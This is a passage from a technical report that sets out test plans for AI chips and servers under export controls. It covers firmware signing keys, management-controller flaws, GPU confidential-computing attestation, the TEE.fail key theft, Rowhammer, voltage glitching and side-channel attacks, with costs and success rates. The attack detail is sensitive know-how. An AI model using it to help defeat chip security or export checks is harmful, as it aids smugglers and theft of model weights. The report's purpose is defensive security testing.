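A cloud customer will want protected mode switched on, but a smuggler can leave it off, which makes about 300 times as many registers readable. Tests for export control should therefore concentrate on ordinary mode, even though Nvidia's security documents mostly cover protected mode.

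Attacks can also run from the GPU to the host. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes GPUBreach, which uses a flaw in Nvidia's driver to turn an attack on GPU memory into control of the whole computer. The attack took under 20 seconds on a workstation card, and the researchers confirmed the driver flaw on other Nvidia GPUs. A malicious customer could start such an attack in a data centre that rents out its GPUs, so the driver needs testing against attacks from both the host and the GPU.

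### Signing keys and the update path

A chip can pass every test described so far and still run an attacker's firmware if the attacker has the vendor's signing key. Stealing the key would probably leave no trace on the chip, so testers have to examine how the vendor handles its keys. They should check where the keys are kept, how many people must approve a signature, and whether test chips use different keys from chips on sale. The vendor should also have a log of everything it has signed, which testers can compare with its published releases, and it should explain any entry that has no matching release.

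Vendors have mishandled keys. In an internet-wide scan, Moore found 13,669 management devices using private keys that anyone could extract from published firmware. These keys protected network connections and could not be used to sign firmware. But Moore also found that one vendor's controller checked firmware using a key stored in a file that a user could replace. An attacker could substitute their own key and sign any firmware without stealing the vendor's key.

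The vendor should also show that it could recover from the theft of a signing key. Testers could ask it to retire a key on a few sample chips, then confirm that those chips reject firmware signed with that key. If the only key a chip accepts is fixed in the silicon, the vendor cannot replace a stolen key on chips it has already sold. Before making a chip's firmware part of its export controls, a government should know whether the vendor can replace a stolen key.

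Updates are risky because the chip has to read an update file before it can verify it. Moore found BMC firmware that relied on lengths stated in an update file before checking the signature, so a malformed file could overrun the controller's memory. Testers should fuzz the code that reads the file before the signature check. They should also cut the power midway through updates and check what state the chip is in afterwards.

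Inspectors should also confirm that an update has happened without relying on the controller's own report. iLOBleed, malware discovered in Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) management controllers in 2021, faked upgrades while remaining installed. An infected controller would have reported a false version number, but reading the flash chip directly could have exposed the malware.

### Why the management controller is in scope

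The BMC belongs in the test even though it is not part of the GPU and another company may have written its firmware. Whoever controls it can change much of what the GPU depends on. NVIDIA's offensive security team found its 18 BMC flaws in firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), without the source code. On a real machine, the team used the controller to write to the memory that holds the host's start-up settings and switch off the host's Secure Boot.

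How much a flaw in the baseboard management controller (BMC) matters depends on the attacker. Someone stealing model weights could use it to move from the management network to the host, which may store the weights or pass them to the GPU. In export control, the attacker is the owner, who already has the BMC's password and gains less from breaking in. The BMC would matter much more in that case if a location check used its network connection or if tamper warnings passed through it.

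CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC firmware, is the clearest case of a BMC flaw that attackers later used. Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* explains that the firmware could let requests from the server's own host skip the login, but identified a request's origin from a field that the sender could set. An outsider could therefore pose as the host and create an administrator account. Because AMI supplies many server makers, Eclypsium expected the flaw to affect more than a dozen of them.

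Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found the flaw while following up a similar one that AMI had patched in 2023. The 2023 patch worked, but a new flaw had appeared near the patched code. The firmware files were not encrypted, so the researchers could reconstruct the code and run it in an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. They then confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670 server. A government team could have done most of this with the downloaded firmware, the 2023 advisory and ordinary software tools.

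CISA (2025) added the MegaRAC flaw to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack on 25 June 2025, about three months after its disclosure. It was the first BMC flaw on the list, according to Eclypsium's *A Historic First*. MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025), a server maker's notice from June, reports that AMD knew of no attacks using the AMD flaw. Attackers needed administrator rights on the server to exploit that flaw, but only access to the management network to exploit the MegaRAC one.

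The parts a BMC manages can also be used to attack it. Moore points out that the BMC requests a description from each network card, power supply and GPU over an internal connection that does not authenticate the replies. A counterfeit or second-hand part could send a malformed reply, so testers should build a fake component that does this and check how the BMC responds.

### What AI models change

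Moore's findings came from an audit of 282 BMC firmware versions from 40 vendors. AI models helped to unpack the files, reconstruct the code, suggest flaws and try to disprove them. Moore then tested promising leads in emulators and on nine physical servers. The audit produced 620 leads and 123 confirmed findings, 23 of them of critical or high severity.

Moore had reserved 35 official vulnerability numbers, and TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported "more than a dozen" new flaws, so the figure of 123 is not a count of new vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Even the lower count is striking for a type of product that researchers had studied for over a decade. *Lights Out BMC Research*, from Moore's company runZero, lists AMI MegaRAC and OpenBMC among the affected products. OpenBMC is open-source firmware that several companies, including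 Nvidia, build on.

The work used 38 billion tokens (the units of text that models process) over one month. Moore gives no price, but at an assumed average of $1 per million tokens the work would have cost $38,000, compared with about $29,000 a month for a specialist in the pilot budget. Half of the tokens went on measuring devices across the internet, which a chip test would not need. Unpacking and analysing the firmware used 5% and developing exploits used 6%, so together they would have cost about $4,200 at the assumed price.

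Human time and hardware needs are harder to reduce. In mid-July, 273 of the 313 leads Moore was tracking were still blocked. Moore calls triage and investigation "the real cost". A government team that bought more computing without adding people and test servers would probably have more unproven leads.

Using several models helps. Moore gave eight of them the same piece of HPE controller firmware and compared their answers on twelve issues. All eight reported the same six issues, but two others each appeared in only one model's results. Some models overstated a problem, and some reported a protection that the code did not contain. Reporting a nonexistent protection is especially dangerous in a security review, because testers may stop looking where the flaw is.

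Moore's audit covered management controllers, so it doesn't measure how well models would do on GPU firmware. Most of Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed-source, but the main firmware for the GPU System Processor (GSP) ships as files with the driver, and the open-source driver code shows how the host communicates with it. An attacker could give both to a model today, and official testers could add the firmware's source code.

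The same savings also help attackers, as the cost formula shows. Suppose a reusable firmware attack costs $5 million to develop and almost nothing to repeat, and forbidden buyers will pay $10,000 extra for each unlocked chip. A smuggler would break even at 500 chips. If AI cut the development cost to $500,000, the smuggler would break even at 50, so the attack would be worthwhile for much smaller operations. The tenfold fall is illustrative, but any fall in development cost lowers the break-even number in proportion.

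AI also makes it easier to compare a patched firmware file with the previous version and work out what the vendor fixed. Owners then have less time to install an update before an attack appears, which makes any backlog of unfixed flaws more dangerous. Testers can use the same method. The AMI and Supermicro cases both involved a new flaw near an earlier fix, so the team should use its models to check every security patch for mistakes before the vendor releases it. It should also search the existing firmware again when a much better model appears, even if the code hasn't changed, because attackers will have the new model too.

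## Testing secure enclaves and attestation

Secure boot controls which code starts on a GPU. A developer who sends model weights to someone else's data centre also needs to know what the machine is running and whether its operator can read the weights. Nvidia's protected mode for GPUs is designed to address both concerns. It works only with an enclave on the host processor, and the most serious published attack on the combination went through the host.

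### How the two enclaves work together

The developer's software runs in a protected virtual machine on the host. The host processor encrypts this machine's memory, so an operator who reads it sees only encrypted data. The GPU can't read this memory either, so the virtual machine and the GPU have to exchange data through memory that the operator can also access.

First, the GPU driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU System Processor (GSP) agree on a shared secret. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the driver and the GSP use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, a way of agreeing on a secret over a line that others can read. On an H100, they then derive 44 session keys from the secret, so that different parts of the GPU don't share keys.

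The driver encrypts each block of data and places it in a "bounce buffer", an area of ordinary host memory. The GPU copies the block, decrypts it and stores it in a protected region that takes up most of the GPU's memory. Results return by the same route. Every message has a tag that reveals any alteration, and both ends count the messages. Because the count feeds into the encryption, identical messages look different once encrypted, and the receiver rejects an old message that someone resends.

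On the H100, a hardware firewall stops the host from reading this memory region, and the memory is sealed inside the chip's package. Some newer cards keep their memory outside the package, where it is easier to reach. According to release notes from NVIDIA (2025), one of these cards, the RTX PRO 6000, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its memory.

Before sending anything valuable, the developer asks for attestation. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the process for the H100:

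1. The verifier, a program in the virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. It starts with Nvidia's root certificate and ends with one for the key that signs the GPU's reports. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a hostile driver could supply a false one.
2. It asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
3. The GPU signs a report with 64 measurements, each containing a hash of a piece of firmware or a setting.
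4. The verifier downloads Nvidia's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch is a failure.
5. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state. Until then, the driver refuses to run any work.

The host processor produces a separate signed report on the virtual machine, which Intel calls a quote. The developer has to check both reports, because neither processor can attest to the other.

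### What researchers found in the H100's protected mode

Gu and colleagues acted as a hostile operator and tested the firewall first. The table gives the full results of their scan of the H100's control registers.

| Result of a read | Protection off | Protection on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 registers) |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

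The firewall hides nearly everything. It also makes the remaining exposure harder to study, because a read could return zero either when the register is protected or when nothing exists at that address. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain what the 1,042 readable registers do and why they need to stay readable. A government team could make that explanation a condition of the test. It should also read those registers repeatedly while different models run, since a harmless-looking counter might reveal what the GPU is doing. The published scan covered only reads, so the team should test writes too.

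The researchers then traced six paths that data takes between the virtual machine and the GPU. They recorded the traffic and inspected the shared memory from the host's side.

| Path | What it carries | What a hostile host can learn or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | Management commands and replies | Can read the details of the queue, and may be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands |
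| Transfers through the GSP | Blocks of data that the driver reads or writes | May be able to infer the size of a transfer from its timing |
| Memory faults | Reports of failed memory accesses | Can see that a fault has occurred |
| Unified virtual memory | Instructions for moving data between host and GPU memory | Can read and alter some queue pointers and progress signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Orders to wipe freed memory | Can read the orders and alter the signals that report completion |
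| CUDA, Nvidia's platform for GPU programs | Model weights, user data and program code | Unknown |

On the command path, the driver encrypts the content of each command but leaves its metadata readable, including sequence numbers, the number of parts in the command, and pointers to the next item in the queue. Having more than one part often reveals a command's type. The pointers are more worrying because the host can change them. Gu and colleagues warn that this could reorder commands or make the GPU skip some, though they don't report using it to corrupt a real workload. Testers could attempt such corruption on a model whose correct output they know.

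The timing signal came from 4,394 transfers over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, because most of that time was the command's fixed overhead. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer. The researchers recommend making all transfers take the same time or adding random delays.

None of this exposed any weights or prompts. In a summary of the work, Gu and colleagues conclude that protected mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". That is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about theft, but less so for two states that use enclaves to verify an agreement, since one could learn when the other is training a model and perhaps what kind. Testers can measure this leak by running one of ten known workloads at random and asking a colleague who sees only the metadata and timings to identify it. A success rate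 well above 10% would show a useful leak.

The largest gap concerns CUDA, the path that carries the weights. Its main software is closed, so the researchers could see which keys it requested but not how it used them, and they could only reason about what Nvidia ought to be encrypting. Testers without the source code can fill a model's weights with a distinctive pattern, load the model, and search the shared memory for that pattern. Finding it would prove a serious failure, but its absence would be weaker evidence that the weights are protected, because the software might have rearranged the data. If testers get access to Nvidia's source code, CUDA's use of its keys would be a good first thing to examine.

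The study's H100 also ran older firmware than the minimum in NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, so testers need to repeat the measurements on a current version. Newer processors and GPUs can encrypt the link between them in hardware, which removes the need for bounce buffers. Support for this began to reach Linux in February 2026. Hardware encryption should close some of these leaks, but testers will have to examine the new path from the beginning.

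### How TEE.fail forged the host's report

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a private company published an attack on the host's side of the system. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto et al.) describes an interposer that sits between a server's memory and its processor and records the encrypted traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but the team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

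The attack works because server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same place always produces the same ciphertext. (The link to the GPU avoids this by counting messages.) An attacker can't decrypt the memory directly, but if the data has only a few possible values, they can learn which ciphertext corresponds to each one. Signing software handles its secret key in small pieces, each with few possible values. By matching the repeated ciphertexts, the researchers recovered an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation.

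The researchers also had to control the host's operating system, as an operator or owner does, because their equipment could observe only one memory channel and they needed the relevant data to pass through it.

The team took the signing key from a fully updated machine that Intel's system rated as trusted. With it, they could sign a report certifying any computer as running a genuine protected virtual machine. They then presented an Nvidia attestation report from a different computer as their own. Two applications, a programming notebook host and a chat interface for a language model, accepted this evidence even though the work ran without enclave protection.

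The verifier accepted a genuine Nvidia report about another machine because it trusted the host's forged report. The attack did not break the GPU itself. If a developer had released weights to such a machine, the operator could have copied them with equipment that cost less than $1,000. That is within the budget of a hobbyist, the lowest category on RAND's scale, although developing the method took a skilled university team.

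Protecting the attestation key better would not be enough, because the researchers also recovered an application's private key directly from an enclave on a blockchain network, which gave them access to that network's master key. They also recovered signing keys on AMD's latest server processors, where a newer feature hides encrypted memory from the host's software but doesn't stop the interposer from reading the traffic on the wires. The driver keeps the GPU's session keys in memory with the same kind of encryption, so a red team should try to recover those as well. Reading weights from memory with this method would be much harder, because weights have far more possible values than the pieces of a key.

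Two related attacks appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail, The Hacker News (2025) reported. WireTap, from the same group as TEE.fail, also recorded memory traffic passively. Battering RAM, from a separate group, used an interposer that actively redirected memory accesses. Both worked on older DDR4 memory, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes them as specific to its third-generation Xeon processors. TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, the type used in current servers, so buying newer hardware no longer protects against it.

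### When "out of scope" is a reasonable reply

Intel replied that it still considers physical attacks like TEE.fail out of scope. AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Both companies expect the data centre to keep attackers away from the hardware. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also said that a microcode update can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as those processors are in use.

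Nvidia's position is less clear. In its white paper, Nvidia excludes sophisticated physical attacks but also states a goal that interposers on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. It leaves the protection of host memory to the processor's maker, so that goal depends on Intel and AMD, which both decline to promise such protection. A government should ask Nvidia in writing whether an attack like TEE.fail is covered.

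The companies' reply is reasonable when the customer trusts the data centre and mainly fears outsiders. A hacker who takes over the host's software from another country can't attach an interposer, and neither can another customer renting a machine in the same building. A large cloud company also has guards, cameras and a reputation to protect. The enclave still protects the customer in that setting, and the remaining risk is mostly a technician who has access to the machine and a few minutes alone with it.

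Physical attacks on secure enclaves matter when the person with the hardware is the adversary. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) accepts that the TEE.fail attacks need physical access, but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is slightly too broad, since enclaves are also useful against malicious software, but it is a fair criticism of products sold to people who don't trust the operator.

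Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that enclave protection extends to "on-premises model deployments", in which a developer's model runs on hardware in the customer's own building. The customer then controls physical access to the hardware. So does a smuggler who keeps an exported chip in a warehouse, or a state that has its own data centre and intends to break an AI agreement it has signed.

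Products built on these enclaves can inherit the exclusion. *PAL*M* (2026), a system for proving facts about how a model was trained or run, also puts memory interposers and physically swapped GPUs out of scope. An official who read only a description of such a system might miss these exclusions and think it could verify a treaty. A test plan should trace each security claim down to the hardware and list every attack that the developers of any layer have excluded.

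Some operators have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or by accepting only listed processors in secure locations. These checks are sensible for a company choosing where to send its data, but they are of little use for export control, where the question is whether the owner has moved the machine.

### Matching the GPU's report to the host's

The first test that follows from TEE.fail is whether a verifier detects that the two reports come from different machines. Customers may have to do much of this checking themselves. In *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), CENSUS, a security company in Athens, tested H100s on Google's cloud. Intel's service for checking both reports together did not work there at the time, so CENSUS's engineers linked the reports by hand.

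Their server created a new certificate and put its hash in the host processor's report. The client checked that report, then opened an encrypted connection with that certificate and received the GPU's attestation result through it. This ties the GPU's evidence to the connection, and the connection to the host, but only if the host's report is genuine. Someone with a stolen Intel key could forge a report containing the hash of their own certificate and forward GPU evidence from anywhere.

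*C8s* (2026), a design for running protected workloads across many servers, puts the GPU's evidence in one combined report and uses the host processor as the trust anchor. This should prevent accidental mix-ups, but an attacker with a stolen host key could probably defeat it because the design relies on trust in the host.

Testers need two servers for this test, and could rent the second from a cloud company. They should first present the host's report from one server with the GPU's report from the other, without tampering with either machine. A verifier fails if it accepts the pair. They should then repeat the test with a forged host report. They can set up the verifier to trust a test certificate and sign the forgery with the matching key, so they don't need to steal a key.

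Even perfect matching would not protect against a stolen host key, because an attacker could plug a genuine GPU into an unprotected server, whose driver would hold the session keys. Matching would still stop a server with no suitable GPU from using another machine's report, which matters if a government uses the reports to count or register chips. To protect weights from a forged host, the developer would need a way to encrypt them to a key that only the GPU holds.

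### Stale reports and incomplete measurements

A genuine report can also be out of date. To detect this, the verifier sends a nonce, a random number used once, which the GPU must include in the report it signs. *EnclaveX* (2026), which combines host and GPU enclaves for AI work, describes this step for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs. Testers should save a valid report and present it again later, with the old nonce and with a new one.

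Testers should also check who chooses each nonce. In CENSUS, the client chose the nonce for the host's report, but the server chose the nonce for the GPU's report. A dishonest server could reuse an old nonce and supply the old GPU report that went with it. CENSUS relied on the host's report to show that the server was honest, an assumption that TEE.fail breaks. Having the client choose both nonces would be a simple improvement.

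A fresh attestation report describes the machine only at the moment it is signed. An operator might pass attestation and then reset the GPU, swap it for another or turn protection off. Each of these changes should destroy the session keys and halt the work. Testers should try all of them during a long job and measure how quickly the developer's software detects each one. NVIDIA recommends repeating attestation regularly but leaves the schedule to the user.

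The GPU's "ready" state needs its own test. According to Nvidia's release notes, the GPU is already marked ready when it starts in developer mode. This mode opens performance counters that Nvidia otherwise disables because they could reveal what a program is doing. Attestation correctly fails in this mode, but a customer who skipped attestation and relied on the ready signal could run secret work on a GPU with these counters open. A tester can start the GPU in this mode and see which customers' software refuses to continue.

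The verifier looks up reference values for whatever firmware version is listed in the attestation report, so an old version with a known flaw may match its own reference file. Whether the GPU passes then depends on whether Nvidia has withdrawn that file or the customer has set a minimum version. Testers should attest a GPU with outdated but genuine firmware and record the result under the default settings, which many customers will never change.

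CENSUS also found that the GPU's attestation report covers its firmware but doesn't show that the driver on the host is genuine. A malicious driver could interfere with the key exchange between the host and the GPU, so the host's attestation report has to cover the driver. Testers can make a harmless change to the driver and check that the verifier rejects the virtual machine.

Some of the host's reference values can't be checked independently. CENSUS could not rebuild Intel's TDX module, the software that isolates protected virtual machines, to compare it with the measurement in the attestation report. Google also did not publish the source code of the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. In both cases the customer can confirm that the code hasn't changed, but must trust Intel or Google about what it does.

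### Revoking a stolen key

The key stolen in TEE.fail came from a trusted machine, and nothing in the forged reports would have shown the theft. An attacker can use one such key to sign reports for any number of computers until Intel revokes it. In the earlier cost formula, the physical work is therefore a one-off cost that can be spread over every forged report.

Testers could check whether every verifier rejects a stolen key within 24 hours of the vendor learning of the theft. The vendor could revoke the keys of a few sample machines without telling the people who run the verifiers, and the testers would measure how long each verifier continued to accept those machines. They should also block each verifier's connection to the revocation server. If the verifier still accepts a revoked machine's certificate, an operator who controls the network can keep a revoked key in use.

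A stolen attestation key can be revoked only after someone notices the theft. Testers could use one test key to sign reports from 100 machines at once and see whether anyone raises an alarm. This would make a single processor appear to be in many places, which should be easy to spot, but only if a vendor or verifier keeps the records needed to compare reports.

Replacing the key on a compromised machine does little good while the hardware weakness remains, because the owner can extract the new key too. The vendor would have to reject that processor permanently, which could hurt an honest person who later bought it second-hand.

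Nvidia could replace some of a GPU's keys more easily than others. The GPU derives the key that signs its attestation reports partly from measurements of its firmware, so a firmware update that changes those measurements should produce a new key. Verifiers would also have to stop accepting the old firmware, or someone who had stolen the old key could keep using it. No update can change the device identity key in the chip's fuses. If someone extracted that key, Nvidia's only remedy would be to permanently revoke the chip's identity.

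A revocation system also doesn't prevent misuse by the vendor. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private keys that certify its processors' reports, so it could sign a false report that passed every check. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but a foreign government relying on the reports to verify an agreement with the United States would still have to consider whether the US government could compel Intel to do it.

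### Keeping tenants apart

Tenants are customers who use the same hardware, either at the same time or one after another. There are several ways to divide a GPU between them. Wang and Oswald (2024), in *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*, compare three from Nvidia:

- Multi-Process Service runs several programs together without fully separating their memory addresses, so it is unsuitable for customers who don't trust one another.
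- Virtual GPUs give each customer a separate address space.
- Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) goes further and gives each customer a separate share of the compute cores, memory and cache.

Protected mode has offered fewer ways to share a GPU. NVIDIA's August 2025 software gave each protected virtual machine a whole GPU and did not support Multi-Process Service. CENSUS tried to turn on MIG in its protected virtual machine but failed, and could not determine why. Customers who want an enclave on a shared GPU should therefore ask for a demonstration on the exact cloud service they plan to use.

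Where tenants share a GPU, a good first test is whether two cooperating programs can pass a message across the boundary between them, for instance by slowing each other down in a pattern. Testers can report the speed of this channel in bits per second. A fast channel shows testers where to look, but it doesn't prove that one tenant can steal another's secrets, because a victim won't cooperate. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that used the GPU's shared address-translation hardware to challenge MIG's isolation, so testers should try that route too.

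When tenants use the same GPU one after another, each depends on memory scrubbing, which wipes the GPU's memory between tenants. To test it, the first tenant's program can fill the memory with a known pattern, and the second's can then search for any trace of it. Testers should repeat this after a normal shutdown, a crash and a sudden reset. They should also forge the unprotected completion signals that Gu and colleagues found, to see whether this makes the driver reuse memory that the GPU has not yet wiped.

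The links between GPUs are a separate risk. In Hopper's eight-GPU protected mode, all eight GPUs and their four switches belong to one virtual machine, so no other tenant should be using the links. But Nvidia left the traffic on them unencrypted to make it faster, so the danger is that someone taps them. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data. It adds that the attacker would need a scarce analyser for Nvidia's proprietary link, would probably have to modify the circuit board, and might disturb the signal enough for the user to notice.

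Those obstacles are real, but the difficulty they add has only been estimated, as with the $170,000 figure that TEE.fail overturned. A red team should find out what the attack costs by attempting it, particularly if Hopper servers will hold valuable weights in buildings the developer doesn't control.

Blackwell encrypts the links, but the feature took time to reach customers. Nvidia's white paper described encrypted eight-GPU operation in August 2025, but the release notes from the same month listed support for only one GPU per virtual machine. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another forum thread, a user later reported eight-GPU systems working with the newer 590 driver. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the links as encrypted on multi-GPU systems. A tester should confirm that the links are encrypted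 on the delivered server, with the installed driver, before accepting the encryption as a security feature.

Long jobs can exhaust the encryption's message counter, which must never repeat under the same key, so the software has to replace keys from time to time. According to Nvidia's white paper, its software does this automatically. But according to the release notes, key replacement was not yet available for Blackwell or for Hopper's eight-GPU mode, and in the latter an application crashes when the counter runs out. Crashing is much safer than reusing a number, which could expose data. Testers should ask Nvidia for a build that starts the counter near its limit, and check that the GPU stops when it reaches it.

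## Testing the silicon against physical attack and tampering

Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its protected mode should withstand, so a government that needs to know how well Nvidia's chips resist an owner with workshop tools has to test them. Physical attacks range from programs that anyone can run to laboratory work costing thousands of dollars a day. The table gives rough planning figures for the four main kinds, from cheapest to most expensive.

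| Attack | Equipment | Rough cost of equipment | Chips used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory disturbance | Software and an ordinary server | Rent for the server | Usually none |
| Fault injection | A microcontroller and soldering tools, then a generator of electromagnetic pulses | $50 to $50,000 | A few |
| Power and electromagnetic side channels | Oscilloscope, probes and amplifiers | $10,000 to $200,000 | None to a few |
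| Invasive analysis | Grinding and etching tools, electron microscope, ion beam | $5,000 a day at a hired laboratory | Ten or more |

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away unless the memory refreshes it every few hundredths of a second. A program that opens the same row of memory cells many thousands of times between refreshes can flip some of the bits in neighbouring rows. This attack, called Rowhammer, needs no physical access.

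*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack to work on a separate graphics card. It produced eight bit flips on an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card. A single flip in the right place reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. The same method produced no flips on an A100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

Later teams did much better on the same card. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare the results:

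| Attack on the RTX A6000 | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 |
| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 |

A tester who reported in 2025 that the A6000 was barely vulnerable would have underestimated its vulnerability by a factor of about 7,000. GPUThor later worked out how the GPU merges repeated requests and when the memory applies its built-in defence, which made it possible to hammer the target rows of the same memory much harder.

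Nvidia recommends error correction as the main defence. On these cards it repairs one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detects two, but three can go undetected. With error correction off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips across four card models. With it on, the A6000 had an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until it was reset. The researchers also used some of these errors to take control of the host computer. Finding suitable errors took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

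It isn't clear how much of this applies to AI accelerators. All the vulnerable cards use GDDR6 memory, which sits on the circuit board, whereas the H100 has stacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM) inside its package. GPUThor caused no bit flips in a gigabyte of HBM on an A30, another data-centre GPU, or on several newer cards with GDDR6. But HBM is not immune in principle. The GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which bits in HBM2, an older type, began to flip after about 20,000 activations.

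Rowhammer is most dangerous to cloud customers who share a GPU, but a chip's owner might also use it. The GPU System Processor's main firmware sits in GPU memory after the signature check, so a bit flip there could alter approved code. The published attacks had other targets, so a red team should test whether the firmware can be attacked this way.

Testers should first count bit flips with error correction off, if the chip allows it, and then look for uncorrectable errors with it on. If 100 hours of hammering produce none, the team can be 95% confident that the true rate is below three per 100 hours. That would be a reasonable pass, but only for the hammering patterns tested, so the team should repeat the test whenever someone publishes a better pattern. The team should use cards it can spare, because the A6000 permanently retires a row of memory after an uncorrectable error and flags itself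 as defective after nine such errors in one bank or 512 overall.

### Fault injection

A processor works reliably only within a certain range of supply voltages. An attacker who lowers the voltage for an instant during a signature check may get the chip to accept code it should reject, even if the firmware has no flaws.

*One Glitch to Rule Them All* (Buhren and Krachenfels, 2021) describes a physical attack on AMD's server processors, which contain a separate security processor that manages protected virtual machines and signs their attestation reports. The researchers connected a $30 microcontroller to the lines that set the supply voltage, and used a $12 programming device to rewrite the flash chip. By disturbing the voltage during start-up, they got the security processor to accept their own public key in place of AMD's, after which it accepted any firmware they had signed.

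Fewer than one attempt in 500 succeeded, but the equipment ran unattended and made about 1,100 attempts an hour. Once the researchers had found the right settings, the average wait for a success was 13.5 minutes on the oldest of three processor generations and 46.5 minutes on the newest. Getting the first success on a new processor took less than six hours.

The researchers then extracted the secrets used to derive the processors' attestation keys, which would let them forge reports for any firmware version. They also read out the start-up code and decrypted the firmware that AMD had encrypted on its newest generation. Anyone with the decrypted firmware can search it for flaws that affect every chip of that generation.

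The attack could also be cheap to repeat on many machines. Preparing the server with the newest processor took under four hours. Assuming labour costs $100 an hour, the attack would cost about $440 per machine, including parts. The altered firmware needs a new glitch at each restart, but the microcontroller is small enough to leave inside the server. If an AI chip were this easy to glitch, it would undermine Ansari's argument that physical attacks don't scale.

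However, these were host processors, and the success rates may differ on a GPU with different power circuits and start-up code. In NCC Group's review, testers used a fault to get past secure boot on a data-centre device, which suggests that the problem extends beyond AMD. Buhren and Krachenfels mention an Nvidia patent for circuits that monitor one another's power supplies for voltage disturbances. They consider the idea promising but warn that it might miss some disturbances, and a patent doesn't show that any product uses it.

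Encrypting the commands to the voltage regulator would not solve the problem either, because an attacker could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator inside the chip would still leave the chip exposed to electromagnetic pulses, which can cause faults without electrical contact. More promising remedies are to repeat each critical check in a different way, add several kinds of sensor, and make the chip wait after a failed start. About one in 775 attempts succeeds against the newest AMD processor, so if each attempt took a minute instead of three seconds, an attacker would need about 13 hours on average.

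A reasonable pass criterion would be 500,000 attempts, spread over several chips and many settings, none of which gets a chip to run unsigned code. At the speed of the AMD attack, this would take about 19 days. The number is close to the 486,695 attempts the researchers made on the newest processor, of which 170 succeeded. The testers must also show that their equipment can disturb the chip, for instance by causing errors in a harmless program. Otherwise, the attempts could have failed because of an equipment fault, such as a loose wire.

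### Power and electromagnetic side channels

A chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the data it is processing. An attacker can record them while the chip uses a secret key, guess a small part of the key, and check statistically which guess best fits the recordings. Repeating this for each part reveals the whole key.

The attack on certified Infineon chips used about €11,000 of equipment. That is a poor guide to the cost of attacking a GPU, because a security chip is small and electrically quiet. A large AI accelerator can draw as much as 1,200 watts, and its security processor uses very little of that, so its signal is buried in noise from the rest of the chip. The number of recordings an attacker needs rises with the square of the noise, so ten times the noise requires about 100 times as many recordings. An owner can reduce the noise by leaving the compute cores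 idle and placing a small probe directly over the security processor, and testers should do the same.

They can look for a leak before attempting to extract a key. In the usual test, they record many operations on one fixed input and many on random inputs, then compare the two groups at each instant:

**t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)**

In each group, m is the average measurement, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of recordings. Testers usually treat a value of t above 4.5 or below −4.5 as a leak. Such a result shows that the emissions depend on the data, but not that anyone could recover the key, so the team then has to try to recover it.

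How often the chip uses a key matters as much as how strongly the chip leaks information about it. If the chip signed one report a second, its owner could collect a million recordings in about 12 days. If it used the key only once at each start-up, and a restart took a minute, that would take nearly two years. Limiting how often the chip signs reports is therefore a simple defence. Splitting the key into random shares that change with each use is a stronger one.

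A good result would be no detectable leak in a million signatures on each of two chips, measured first with the probe outside the package and then with it over exposed silicon. Only the second measurement risks damaging a chip. The vendor should repeat the test whenever it changes the signing code or the chip's physical layout.

### Opening the package

Invasive analysis begins with grinding or etching away the package and some of the silicon. A laboratory can then photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. If the chip still works, the laboratory can also probe individual wires with fine needles, infer signals from reflected laser light, or cut and join wires with a focused ion beam.

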